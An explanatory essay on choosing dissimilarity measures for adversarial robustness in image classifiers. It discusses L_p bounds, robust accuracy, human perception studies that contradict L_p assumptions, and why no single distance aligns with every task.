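# Choosing the dissimilarity measure for adversarial robustness

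## What it means to bound a perturbation

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "school bus". Most are now neural networks trained on labelled examples. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that a well-known network, AlexNet, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a different label of their choosing. They chose "ostrich" and got it for every photograph they printed. The average distortion over 64 pictures was about 0.0065 on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. People could hardly see the difference. Szegedy and colleagues named such altered pictures adversarial examples.

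Calling the answer "ostrich" wrong requires a source of correct labels. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call this source the oracle, a function that gives every possible input its true label, or assigns it to a "garbage class" if there is nothing in it to label. In practice the oracle is usually human judgement, and it covers even pictures that no camera took. Each task has its own oracle. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, stress that people define tasks and that the data do not contain them. The same photograph has one correct label if the task is to name the animal and another if it is to tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones.

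Given an oracle, an adversarial example can be defined broadly as any input crafted so that the classifier's answer differs from the oracle's. This definition is hard to use because an attack program may try a great many altered pictures for each original, too many for a person to label. Researchers therefore allow the attacker only small changes and assume that these leave the correct label unchanged. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes the substitute for the human as "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". A bound on the perturbation is a rule for when copying is safe, and the choice of distance determines what "nearby" means.

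The bound is part of a threat model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask anyone who proposes a defence to state what the attacker wants, knows about the classifier, and can do. Work on images often uses "threat model" to mean only the last of these, the set of changes an attacker may make. Without some limit on those changes, an attacker could replace a photograph of a panda with one of an ostrich, and "ostrich" would then be the correct label. A precise limit also makes a claim testable. If researchers claim a defence is robust to L_2 changes of up to 1.5, a counterexample at 1.4 refutes the claim, but one at 3 does not.

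### Three distances on four pixels

L_2 in that claim is one of a family of distances that depend on coordinate differences alone. Write the perturbation as δ, the list of differences between the altered input x′ and the original x. For p of 1 or more, the L_p distance is

L_p = (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p)

With p = 2 this is ordinary Euclidean length. As p grows without limit, the largest single difference dominates the others, so L_infinity is that largest difference. L_0 counts the coordinates that changed. It is grouped with these distances only by convention, because it does not come directly from the formula. Colour pictures have three numbers per pixel, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) counts a pixel once if any of the three differs.

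Changing a four-pixel greyscale image from x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.7, 0.4) to x′ = (0.8, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) gives the perturbation δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0).

- L_0 = 2, because two pixels changed.
- L_2 = √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- L_infinity = 0.4, the size of the larger change.

Brightening all four pixels of the original by 0.25 instead also gives an L_2 of 0.5, but L_0 rises to 4 and L_infinity falls to 0.25. So the three distances rank the two changes differently. None of them accounts for how the pixels are arranged, so shuffling the pixels of both pictures in the same way leaves all three distances unchanged, even if it turns a face into noise.

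A budget, usually written ε, defines a neighbourhood of all inputs within distance ε of the original. Under L_infinity with ε = 0.1, every pixel may change by up to 0.1 in either direction. Under L_0 with a budget of 1, a single pixel may change from black to white while the rest stay fixed. An L_2 budget limits the combined size of the changes, which the attacker can concentrate in a few pixels or spread over many.

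### Robust accuracy as a worst case

Ordinary accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy requires the correct answer across the whole neighbourhood. Write f for the classifier, N(x) for the neighbourhood of x, and y for the correct label of the original. Then

robust accuracy = average over test pairs (x, y) of [ min over x′ in N(x) of 1{f(x′) = y} ]

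where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. One bad point anywhere in N(x) makes the minimum 0, and that picture counts as a failure.

Random testing is a poor substitute for this minimum. Carlini and his co-authors point out that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion times, whereas an attacker looks for the failure on purpose. The gap between ordinary and robust accuracy can be wide. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public ranking of defended classifiers. The top model in its printed table for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, dates from March 2021 and has 92.23% ordinary accuracy and 66.56% robust accuracy for L_infinity changes of at most 8/255.

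Even that lower figure is an upper bound, because computing the minimum exactly is intractable for networks of useful size. Evaluators run attacks instead, and an attack may find nothing only because it is weak. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, count 18 proposed defences that better attacks showed to be less robust than first reported.

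Adversarial training and certified robustness both target the worst case. Adversarial training, as formulated in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), searches the neighbourhood of each training input for the altered input with the highest loss (the numerical penalty for a wrong or hesitant answer). It then adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss at that point, keeping the original label. Certified robustness replaces the search with a mathematical proof that the network's answer is constant throughout the neighbourhood. The share of test inputs that are correctly classified and have such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

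The formula uses only y, the label of the original, and not the correct label of x′. If the neighbourhood contains a picture whose correct label is no longer y, a classifier that labels it correctly is counted as wrong.

### Where the L_p convention came from

Early attacks on learned classifiers did not limit the size of the perturbation. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, date the first publication to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues fooled spam filters by changing the text of emails. Attackers in that literature could even alter every character. Researchers began to require a minimal change in 2013, in work on images.

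Szegedy and colleagues needed a distance because they were looking for the perturbation with the smallest L_2 length that would make the network output a chosen label while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. They were studying how networks generalise, and assumed that a tiny perturbation does not normally change what an object is. They showed that networks violate the corresponding smoothness even close to their training examples. Any reasonable distance would have served that purpose, since the perturbations were too faint to see. The direction of the perturbations, rather than their size, caused the errors. On handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable left a network with 51% accuracy, while far smaller changes in a chosen direction reduced its accuracy to zero.

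Goodfellow and colleagues justified the L_infinity bound by the limited precision of digital images. Ordinary images store 8 bits per pixel and so discard everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. A classifier should not react to differences smaller than this precision, and requiring every coordinate to change by less than the precision is an L_infinity bound. They also used the bound to explain why the attacks work. A unit that computes a weighted sum of n inputs with average weight size m shifts by εmn if each input moves by ε in the worst direction. For 150,000 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and ε = 0.004, about one brightness step, the sum shifts by 6.

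The precision argument covers only very small budgets. It fits the paper's best-known demonstration, in which ε = 0.007 corresponded to the smallest bit of the image after conversion to the network's input scale. For handwritten digits, the same paper used ε = 0.25, roughly 64 brightness steps, because these images are nearly pure ink or no ink and people can still read them easily after the change. RobustBench's budget of 8/255 is also larger than the precision of an 8-bit image. It is justified by the claim that the true label should stay the same, which is a claim about the oracle and can't be established from facts about cameras.

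By 2016 researchers were also using L_0, which brought the number of distances in use to three, and Carlini and Wagner built attacks for each. They wrote that "No distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity" and declined to say which was best. They kept all three because earlier papers had used them, and left the search for a better one to future work. They also said that each domain needs its own metric. Much of the later literature adopted the three distances for images and has not searched for a better one.

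L_p distances remain in use partly because they have practical advantages that any replacement has to match. The first is that they allow attacks that need little computation. For an L_infinity budget of ε, Goodfellow's fast gradient sign method computes one gradient and moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. This made it practical to train on adversarial examples, which in one digit experiment cut the error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

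Stronger attacks take many small steps and after each one return to the nearest point in the neighbourhood, an operation called projection. Projection is simple for L_p balls. If the perturbation is (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) and the L_infinity budget is 0.1, clipping each entry gives (0.1, 0, −0.1, 0). For an L_2 budget of 0.1, multiplying each entry by 0.2 gives (0.06, 0, −0.08, 0). Nobody has a comparably simple method for finding the nearest picture that a person would still call a cat.

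L_p balls also suit proofs. In randomized smoothing, the classifier answers with whichever label wins most often when one adds random Gaussian noise to the input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that the answer then cannot change within a certain L_2 distance. The radius, as *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) writes it, is

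R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p_A and p_B are the shares of noisy copies that receive the winning label and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.25 and shares of 99% and 1%, R is about 0.58. If we know only how the underlying network classifies noisy inputs, the provable region is exactly an L_2 ball. Its round shape comes from the Gaussian noise and is unrelated to human vision.

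Researchers also use L_p budgets because they make results comparable. Gilmer and his co-authors found well over fifty papers with the same rules, in which an attacker must cause an error by perturbing a random test input within an L_p budget. Shared budgets allowed Croce's group to rank models from more than 120 evaluations. *Optimizing Information Loss Towards Robust Neural Networks* (2020) acknowledges that the field lacks generally applicable measures of robustness but keeps L_p because it allows direct comparison with related research. This reason gets stronger as more papers adopt L_p. The convention was still in use in 2026. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) introduces adversarial examples using two pictures whose difference has a very small norm, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) formulates robustness for a general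 perturbation set but uses L_2 for its worked certificate.

Carlini and colleagues offer a more principled defence. They grant that L_p threat models do not match real threats well, but argue that a classifier that fails against L_p-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too. This inference is sound when the realistic attacker can make every L_p-bounded change, as someone who uploads an edited image file can. It is weaker when the attacker can only put a sticker on a road sign and cannot set individual pixels. Robustness inside the L_p ball also gives no assurance of robustness to changes outside it.

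### Four senses of "small"

Much of the difficulty comes from the word "small", which has at least four meanings in this literature, no two of them equivalent. A change is numerically small if its distance under the chosen formula is within budget. It is indistinguishable if a person who compares the two inputs cannot tell them apart, which depends on how long and how carefully the person looks. It is label-preserving if the oracle gives both inputs the same label. It is within an attacker's reach if a real attacker has the means to make it.

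A perturbation can be numerically large and still be hard to notice. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a picture shifted sideways by one pixel. A viewer barely notices the shift, but for most pictures every L_p distance between the original and the shifted copy is large. Fine vertical stripes are the extreme case. The shift turns a row of pixels (0, 1, 0, 1) into (1, 0, 1, 0), so every pixel changes by the maximum amount, but the result is still a picture of fine stripes.

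A numerically small perturbation can change an image's true label. Tramèr and colleagues show a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 after a change to 20 of its 784 pixels. This change is small by pixel count and falls within the budgets that papers on L_0 robustness typically report.

The numerical size of a change doesn't always match how feasible it is for an attacker, most clearly in malicious software. An attacker can rewrite nearly the whole program as long as it still does its job, and has no reason to keep the change small in the features the detector computes. A tiny change can also be impossible to make in the physical world. Carlini and Wagner made a network misclassify photographs by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, but nobody could make that change with paint on a physical object.

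A perturbed input can keep its label without being indistinguishable from the original. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match may crop the picture, or film it off a television screen, to get past an automatic copyright check. Viewers see at once that the picture has changed, but they are happy to watch it because it is still the same match.

A stop sign can illustrate the last two distinctions. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss the sign can knock it over. This is well within the attacker's reach, but any passer-by would notice, so a change within reach need not be indistinguishable. The attacker can instead cover the sign with a picture of another sign. This arguably changes the correct label, so a change within reach need not preserve the label either. A classifier that reports the new sign is then correct, even though the car drives through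 the junction.

Robust accuracy is computed by giving every input in the neighbourhood the original input's label, so it is only valid if the perturbations preserve that label. Security depends on which changes an attacker can make. The images that made adversarial examples famous were indistinguishable from the originals, but researchers measure the numerical size of the change. Gilmer's group looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need to make an indistinguishable change, and as of 2018 had found no compelling example.

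### Sound, complete and aligned

Two properties describe how well a neighbourhood N(x) fits its task. It is sound if it contains no input whose correct label differs from that of x, and complete if it contains every input the attacker could produce without changing the correct label. Completeness depends on the attacker as well as the oracle, which alone determines soundness, so a neighbourhood that is complete against an attacker who can only adjust brightness may be badly incomplete against one who can crop.

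A neighbourhood can easily be sound or complete without being both. The single point {x} is sound but useless, since robust accuracy over it is just ordinary accuracy. The whole input space is complete, but a classifier robust over all of it would have to give every input the same answer, so with ten equally common classes no classifier could have robust accuracy above 10%.

When a distance and a budget ε bound the perturbation, changing ε moves the bound between these extremes. Tramèr and colleagues define, for each input, the size of the smallest perturbation that gives it a different class, excluding changes that only make it unrecognizable. A budget at or above that size is unsound for that input. The size varies between images, so a fixed budget such as 8/255 is sound across a dataset only if it is below the smallest such size in the dataset. Completeness, by contrast, sets a lower limit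 on ε, which must be large enough to include the largest label-preserving change available to the attacker. If that change is larger than the smallest class-changing one, no value of ε gives both properties.

An aligned measure is one for which this conflict never arises. By the definition in Tramèr's paper, a distance is aligned with the oracle if, for any input x, any x₁ with the same correct label as x, and any x₂ with a different one,

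dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂)

Every input in the class of x is then closer to x than any input outside it, so some ball around x contains exactly that class. That ball is sound, and it is complete against any attacker. The condition must hold for all possible inputs, including ones that never occur in a dataset, and a single violation breaks it. It depends only on the order of distances, so squaring them, for example, makes no difference.

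The striped row is a simple example of L_p distances failing. Suppose the task is to tell striped pictures from plain ones, and let x = (0, 1, 0, 1), x₁ = (1, 0, 1, 0) and x₂ = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Both x and x₁ are striped, and x₂ is plain grey. The L_2 distance from x is 2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. The L_infinity distances are 1 and 0.5. The L_0 distance is 4 in both cases, which also fails because the definition requires a strict inequality.

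Every task has an aligned measure, such as the distance that is 0 between two inputs with the same correct label and 1 between any other pair. But computing this distance requires knowing the correct labels, and Tramèr and his co-authors argue that constructing any aligned measure is as hard as solving the classification task.

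## Where L_p distance and human judgement disagree

Researchers who use an L_p budget in place of human judgement rely on two claims. The necessity claim is that images which look alike are always within the budget of each other. The sufficiency claim is that images within the budget of each other always look alike. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, treat the claims separately because they fail in different ways. If necessity fails, an attacker can find deceptive images outside the budget, and a network trained only on changes within it may have no protection against them. If sufficiency fails, some changes within the budget make people see an image as something else, and adversarial training may teach the network to disagree with them.

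The two claims resemble completeness and soundness, with "looks alike" in place of "has the same correct label". But "looks alike" can mean that people can't tell two images apart or only that they give them the same label, and experimenters have tested both.

### Stripes, a patch and some digits

Arithmetic alone is enough to refute the necessity claim. Shifting fine black and white stripes by one pixel reverses every pixel but leaves a picture of fine stripes. In a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, all 50,176 entries of the perturbation are then 1 or −1, and

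L_2 = √(224 × 224 × 1²) = 224

Shifting an image of equally wide black and white stripes by one stripe width barely changes how it looks to a person, but it turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. No two greyscale images of the same size can be farther apart under L_2 or any other L_p distance. Raising the perturbation budget doesn't resolve this disagreement, because an L_2 ball centred on the original image and large enough to include the shifted one includes every possible greyscale image of that size.

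Suppose a photograph of the same size shows a small dark bird against a pale sky. The bird fills a patch of 20 by 20 pixels with a brightness of 0.3, and the sky has a brightness of 0.8. Adding 0.5 to each pixel in the patch erases the bird. The L_2 distance is √(400 × 0.5²) = 10, less than a twentieth of the distance for the stripes, and fewer than 1% of the pixels have changed. An L_2 budget of 10 would be large, but fainter objects can be erased with less. Erasing a 10 by 10 patch that differs from its background by 0.2 gives an L_2 distance of only 2. The L_infinity distance for the bird is 0.5, far above the usual budget of 8/255, so evidence against sufficiency for L_infinity requires a different example.

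Stripes are an extreme case, but L_p distance and human judgement also disagree on ordinary photographs. Sharif and colleagues reproduce two small colour photographs, of a dog and a horse, that other researchers had slightly rotated and shifted. A network classified the altered dog as a cat and the altered horse as a truck, while a person still sees a dog and a horse. For both pictures, the L_2 distance from the original is at least 15.83 out of a possible 55.43, and at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values have changed.

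L_2 distance can place a handwritten digit closer to a digit of another class than to a noisy copy of itself. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, looked for digits of different classes that lie close together, and one of his pairs is a 7 and a 9 with an L_2 distance of 3.21. Adding or subtracting 0.25 at each of a digit's 784 pixels leaves the digit readable but moves it an L_2 distance of 7. L_infinity orders this case correctly, with a distance of 0.25 for the noise and 0.996 for the pair. Goodfellow concludes that some norms are better than others for copying labels to nearby points, but warns that the ranking of the norms changes with the example.

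### Images at the same distance that people name differently

To test sufficiency on people, Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 paid participants in the United States through the website Prolific. Each participant chose one of ten labels for each of 25 small images and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Some saw only unaltered images, and others saw images that an attack had altered only to fool a network. The rest saw images that were about as far from the originals but were designed to fool people as well. Each participant saw only one kind of image, so nobody could spot an altered image by comparing it with its original.

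For L_0, a member of the research team edited 75 handwritten digits by hand in a photo editor, watching the network's output and trying to change as few pixels as possible. The edits changed 4.48% of the pixels on average, or about 35 out of 784, slightly less than the 4.90% that the automatic attack needed. For L_2 and L_infinity, the researchers used photographs from CIFAR-10 and steered the attack with structural similarity (SSIM), a score that compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images in small windows and equals 1 when they are identical. They raised the score for images meant to fool only the network and lowered it for images meant to fool people too.

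The table shows how often participants chose the correct label of the original image.

| Distance | Size of the change | Unaltered images | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_0 | 4 to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L_2 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L_infinity | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The result is clearest for the digits. Participants who saw the hand-edited digits were confident (4.19 out of 5 on average) and almost always gave a label other than the original. The majority vote didn't match the original label for any of the 75. Participants were reading a different digit, so the edits had probably changed the correct label. For the photographs, average confidence fell to about 3, which suggests that many had become hard to recognise as anything.

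The photograph results also depend on large perturbations. An L_infinity distance of 0.1 is about 25 brightness steps, roughly three times the usual 8/255, and at that size even an attack not designed to fool people lowered their accuracy from 91% to 79%. For L_2, Sharif and colleagues found no published threshold for imperceptibility and chose 6 by experiment. They acknowledge that a lower threshold might be sufficient, though it might also rule out successful attacks. Two sets of images at the same L_infinity distance gave accuracies of 79% and 36%, which shows that distance doesn't determine how an image looks to people. The study doesn't show that people would misname photographs at 8/255.

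One possible fix is to give each image its own threshold. Sharif and colleagues note that this would require a way to set the thresholds automatically. The next experiment allowed each image its own threshold, and the L_p distances still failed.

### Turning up a change until someone notices

People notice a change to a normal-sized picture well before they would give the picture a different name. For this reason, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, measured the just-noticeable difference, the point at which a growing change first becomes visible. Participants started from a 299×299-pixel photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed an arrow key to strengthen a change step by step until they saw a difference. They could return to the original at any time. There were 30 trials, one for each of ten kinds of change to each photograph. In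 four further trials, the picture suddenly became very noisy at the twentieth step, to check that participants were paying attention. The analysis uses only the 42 of 68 participants who passed all four checks.

If human perception followed an L_p distance, all just-noticeable versions of an image would lie at the same distance from the original, though that distance could differ between images. But on a scale of 0 to 255 per colour value, the median L_1 distance for the panda was 8,928 when the change affected 96 scattered pixels and 1,068,581, about 120 times as large, when it followed the direction of a fast gradient sign attack. For the macaw, two median L_2 distances were 1,049 and 4,402. For the cat, the median L_infinity distance was 35 for a small block in the centre and 12 for a larger one. L_0 fails because people's ability to see a change in a given set of pixels depends on how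 strong the change is.

These comparisons leave open the possibility that some other p would fit. To rule that out, Sen and colleagues used changes that alter s colour values, each by the same amount a. For such a change

L_p = (s · a^p)^(1/p) = a · s^(1/p)

No choice of p can account for the differences in how easily people notice changes with the same s. Two such changes have the same L_p distance only when they also have the same a, so if L_p distance matched human judgement, people would notice both at the same strength. On the cat, participants noticed a change to 288 red values at a median strength of 62 when the values were scattered at random and 37 when they were around the eyes. On the panda, the median was 57.5 for 288 scattered red values and 31 for all three colours of 96 scattered pixels, which is also 288 values.

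Participants noticed a change to a large central square of the panda at a median strength of 6, but noticed a change to the whole picture, which altered almost nine times as many values, only at 9.5. Under any L_p distance with finite p above zero, the change to the whole picture should have been visible at a lower strength because it altered more values. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black and white fur.

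The L_1 thresholds for the panda photograph show that a small L_1 distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change to go unseen. Staying within a budget of 8,928 isn't necessary, because the typical participant couldn't see gradient-sign changes many times larger. Raising the budget to 1,068,581 admits scattered-pixel changes at a strength that participants easily saw, so staying within that budget isn't sufficient. The thresholds also provide human evidence against necessity, whereas Sharif's paper relies on example images.

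Vision science partly explains the disagreement. According to *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), people see a change more easily in a flat area than in a textured one, where strong local contrast masks it, and they are more sensitive to shifts in red and green than in blue. An L_p distance counts a pixel change of 10 the same in a clear sky as in a gravel path.

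Sen and colleagues tried three alternatives to L_p on the same data, and all of them failed:

- Earth mover's distance treats two images as histograms and computes the least total cost of turning one into the other, where moving more material or moving it farther costs more. People tolerated far more of this movement when the change covered the whole picture than when it filled a small block.
- Structural similarity also took different values at the threshold for different kinds of change. The examples in Sharif's paper show it failing in both directions. The slightly rotated horse scores only 0.36 against its original, while photographs of two different animals score 0.89 against each other, more than the 0.77 between one of them and a noisy copy of itself.
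- A deep embedding is the list of numbers in one of a network's internal layers, here 2,048 numbers from the last hidden layer of a network called Inception V3. On the macaw, the median L_2 distance between embeddings at the threshold was 1.8 for scattered red values and 13.6 for a gradient-based attack. Such a gap is to be expected, because the attack looks for pixel changes that have a large effect inside the network.

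Among the measures tested, the L_3 distance varied least across the just-noticeable images, though it still varied a lot. It is therefore the best of these measures for approximating human judgement of the changes in this study, all of which altered pixel values in place. It would do no better than L_2 on the shifted stripes, where it is also at its maximum. The study used only three photographs, and participants could check the original whenever they liked, which someone inspecting a suspicious upload usually can't do.

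### Human studies from 2025 and 2026

Both claims remain false in general after more recent studies, which mainly add evidence at the L_infinity budgets that researchers use. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people whether photographs of birds had been perturbed. Each participant saw five versions of each of ten photographs: the original and attacks at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. People almost always missed the change at 1/255, but noticed it in most cases at 4/255 and in over 80% at 8/255.

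This evidence suggests that perturbations at the standard budget of 8/255 are perceptible, at least to people looking for them. The task was made easier because participants first saw examples of perturbed images and then saw the same bird several times. The study also did not test whether the perturbations made people misname the bird. So a distance within 8/255 could be sufficient for people to give two images the same label, even if it is not sufficient for the images to look identical.

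The budget alone doesn't determine how visible an attack is either. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a paper about attacks on models that process both images and text, includes two small user studies. In one, ten people saw 40 images from four attacks, all with an L_infinity budget of 16/255, and had to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the remaining two. Since all 40 images were perturbed, these percentages rank the attacks and aren't detection rates. The other study mixed in clean images, and people flagged 27.4% of the images from one of the less visible attacks at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka's participants flagged over 80% at the same budget. The images and instructions differed, so this comparison between studies is loose, but it also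 suggests that attacks with the same budget can differ in visibility.

How people view the image matters too. In *MAME* (2025), Kamao, Ono and colleagues had eight participants look at a fixed point while images flashed beside it for 200 milliseconds. After seeing an original and an altered version, participants saw one of the two again and had to say which it was. The researchers adjusted the strength of the change until about 71% of the answers were correct. At that threshold, pixel contrast, structural similarity and two learned perceptual distances all varied with the kind of change. For two of the three kinds, people also needed a larger change when the image was farther from the centre of their gaze. A distance computed from two images alone can't reflect this, because its value is the same wherever the viewer looks. The sample was small, and the study's purpose was to map which images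 people confuse, not to evaluate attack budgets.

Some researchers now choose budgets by asking people. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six election security experts inspected physical adversarial examples and voted on which changes were imperceptible. Their choices included 16/255 for L_infinity, 2 for L_2 and 20 for L_1. But most of Redgrave and Czajka's participants noticed an L_infinity change of half that size, 8/255, on bird photographs. Researchers therefore can't assume that a budget people have approved for one kind of image and one way of viewing it will suit another.

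Other papers now make more careful claims. *RAID* (2025), a set of altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, explicitly declines to call its changes imperceptible, even at 8/255. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes changes at 8/255 as small but does not claim that they are invisible. By a learned perceptual distance, those changes are about as large as the effect of cropping two pixels and resizing, which nobody would consider an attack.

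### What an L_p test can still establish

Defenders of L_p can give up the necessity claim and still argue, as Carlini and colleagues do, that L_p robustness is a minimum requirement. Enlarging the neighbourhood cannot raise robust accuracy, so a classifier that fails on tiny L_p changes also fails any test that includes them. In Redgrave and Czajka's results, a standard ResNet50 with no adversarial training labelled 73.72% of the unaltered bird photographs correctly and 0.15% under attack at 1/255. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.15% on every larger set of changes that contains the 1/255 ball, including whatever set would match human judgement perfectly.

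This argument is sound. The shifted stripes and the rotated horse show that the ball leaves out some harmless changes, but a minimum requirement doesn't have to cover them all. The argument does need sufficiency, meaning that every image in the ball keeps its correct label. That is a safe assumption for ordinary photographs at 1/255, since people hardly ever see the change, but it is false at the L_0 budget in Sharif's digit experiment, where a classifier can fail the test by labelling an image correctly. The argument therefore holds for small budgets and gets weaker as the budget grows.

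Passing such a test does not show that a classifier is robust to changes outside the ball, and Sharif and colleagues note that leading defences against L_p-bounded attacks failed against small rotations and shifts. In *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Borji (2022) argues that the focus on this minimum requirement has taken attention away from the rest of the problem. He thinks errors caused by visible changes matter just as much, and would measure how a classifier's accuracy falls as changes grow from invisible to obvious, then compare that curve with the human one. His proposal is compatible with the minimum-requirement defence because it keeps L_p tests as one part of a harder evaluation, and he objects to researchers who stop at those tests.

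Researchers can also defend L_p robustness as a well-defined research problem, without claiming that L_p distance matches human perception. This defence rests on L_p distances being much easier to use in testing, computation and proofs than human judgement. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019) replaced the L_1 distance with people's judgements when generating attacks, but adversarial training needs far more altered images than people could look at.

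This second defence assumes neither necessity nor sufficiency, so it holds even if both fail. However, it has no automatic link to security or to human vision. *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review*, a personal essay, compares the field to someone who searches for a lost key under a streetlight. Researchers have thoroughly proved that the key isn't in the lit area, and it turns up just outside. The comparison is fair when a paper presents an L_p guarantee as protection against attackers, but it applies less to work that uses L_p changes to study how networks behave, as the first work on adversarial examples did.

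Few papers seem to have chosen between these defences. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers on attacks and found 27, each with over 100 citations, that used L_p distances. About half of the 27 used them because earlier papers had. A fifth assumed without evidence that they match human perception, and the rest gave no reason. Following earlier papers is a reason if the aim is to compare results on a shared problem, but the experiments contradict the assumption about perception. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary lp-Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) report that researchers still typically choose p without systematically studying how it affects the perturbation's appearance.

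## Why no single measure serves every task

No single formula can correct the failures of L_p distance for every image classifier, however well it models human vision, because one task can require an image to be closer to a second image than to a third, while another task requires the reverse.

Two classifiers receive a red 3, a green 3 and a red 5. One has to identify the digit and the other the colour of the ink. The attacker can redraw or recolour the digit at will.

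1. A distance and a budget can give a neighbourhood that is both sound and complete only if the distance is aligned with the task, meaning that every image with the original's correct label is nearer to it than any image with a different label.
2. Reading digits therefore requires dist(red 3, green 3) < dist(red 3, red 5).
3. Naming colours requires dist(red 3, red 5) < dist(red 3, green 3).
4. No distance satisfies both inequalities, so none is aligned with both tasks.

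This result follows from Tramèr and colleagues' definition of alignment, not from an experiment. It holds for any distance, including one that a neural network has learned from human judgements. Giving each task its own budget doesn't help, because any ball around the red 3 that contains the farther of the other two digits also contains the nearer one.

The argument depends on what the attacker can do. If the attacker can recolour digits but not redraw them, the neighbourhood for naming colours no longer has to contain the red 5. A distance that puts the green 3 nearer than the red 5 then works for both tasks, with a large budget for reading digits and a small one for naming colours.

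The shades of ink determine whether L_2 distance gives the order required for naming colours or the one required for reading digits. Suppose a 3 and a 5 each have 100 inked pixels on a black background, with 70 of them in common. If the inks are pure red (1, 0, 0) and pure green (0, 1, 0), recolouring a red 3 green changes two values by 1 in each of 100 pixels, so the distance is √200, or about 14.1. Redrawing it as a red 5 changes one value by 1 in each of 60 pixels, so the distance is √60, or about 7.7. Recolouring is the larger change, as naming colours requires. With a pale pink (1, 0.8, 0.8) and a pale green (0.8, 1, 0.8), the distance is about 2.8 for recolouring and 11.7 for redrawing, which is the right order for reading digits.

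### Tasks that nest and tasks that cross

Some pairs of tasks can share a measure but need different budgets. Suppose one classifier tells dogs from cats, and another names the breed of a dog but answers "cat" for any cat. Let the distance be 0 between two dogs of the same breed or between two cats, 1 between dogs of different breeds, and 2 between a dog and a cat. Starting from a poodle, a budget of 0.5 includes exactly the poodles, which suits the breed classifier, and a budget of 1.5 includes exactly the dogs, which suits the dog-or-cat classifier.

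This works because every breed belongs to a single species. Two tasks cross if some image x shares its label with an image a in the first task only, and with an image b in the second task only. The red 3 is such an image. If no such image exists, the tasks can always share a measure in which the distance between two images is the number of tasks that give them different labels.

Counting also shows how few groupings a single distance can serve. A distance ranks all other images by how far they are from x. A task is aligned with it only if the class of x consists of x alone, x and its nearest neighbour, x and its two nearest neighbours, and so on. With n images, that allows at most n different classes for x, out of the 2^(n−1) that contain it. For 20 images, that is at most 20 out of 524,288. Nobody would want most of those groupings, so the count exaggerates the practical difficulty, but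 ordinary tasks can also conflict, with each including an image in the class of x that the other excludes.

Rotating a 6 by half a turn makes it a 9. This changes the correct label for a classifier that reads house numbers, but not for one that tells wooden numerals from plastic ones. Mirroring turns a "b" into a "d", but a mirrored photograph of a van still shows a van. Changing a tomato's color from green to red changes the correct label for ripeness but not for species.

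In medical images, changing a few pixels may change the correct label. Small bright specks in a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, can be calcium deposits that a radiologist needs to see. Suppose x shows a left breast with such specks. Flipping x horizontally gives what looks like a right breast with specks, and erasing the few pixels that form the specks gives a left breast without them. Screening for deposits requires a measure that places the flipped image nearer to x, even though nearly every pixel has changed, while sorting images by side requires one that places the image without specks nearer.

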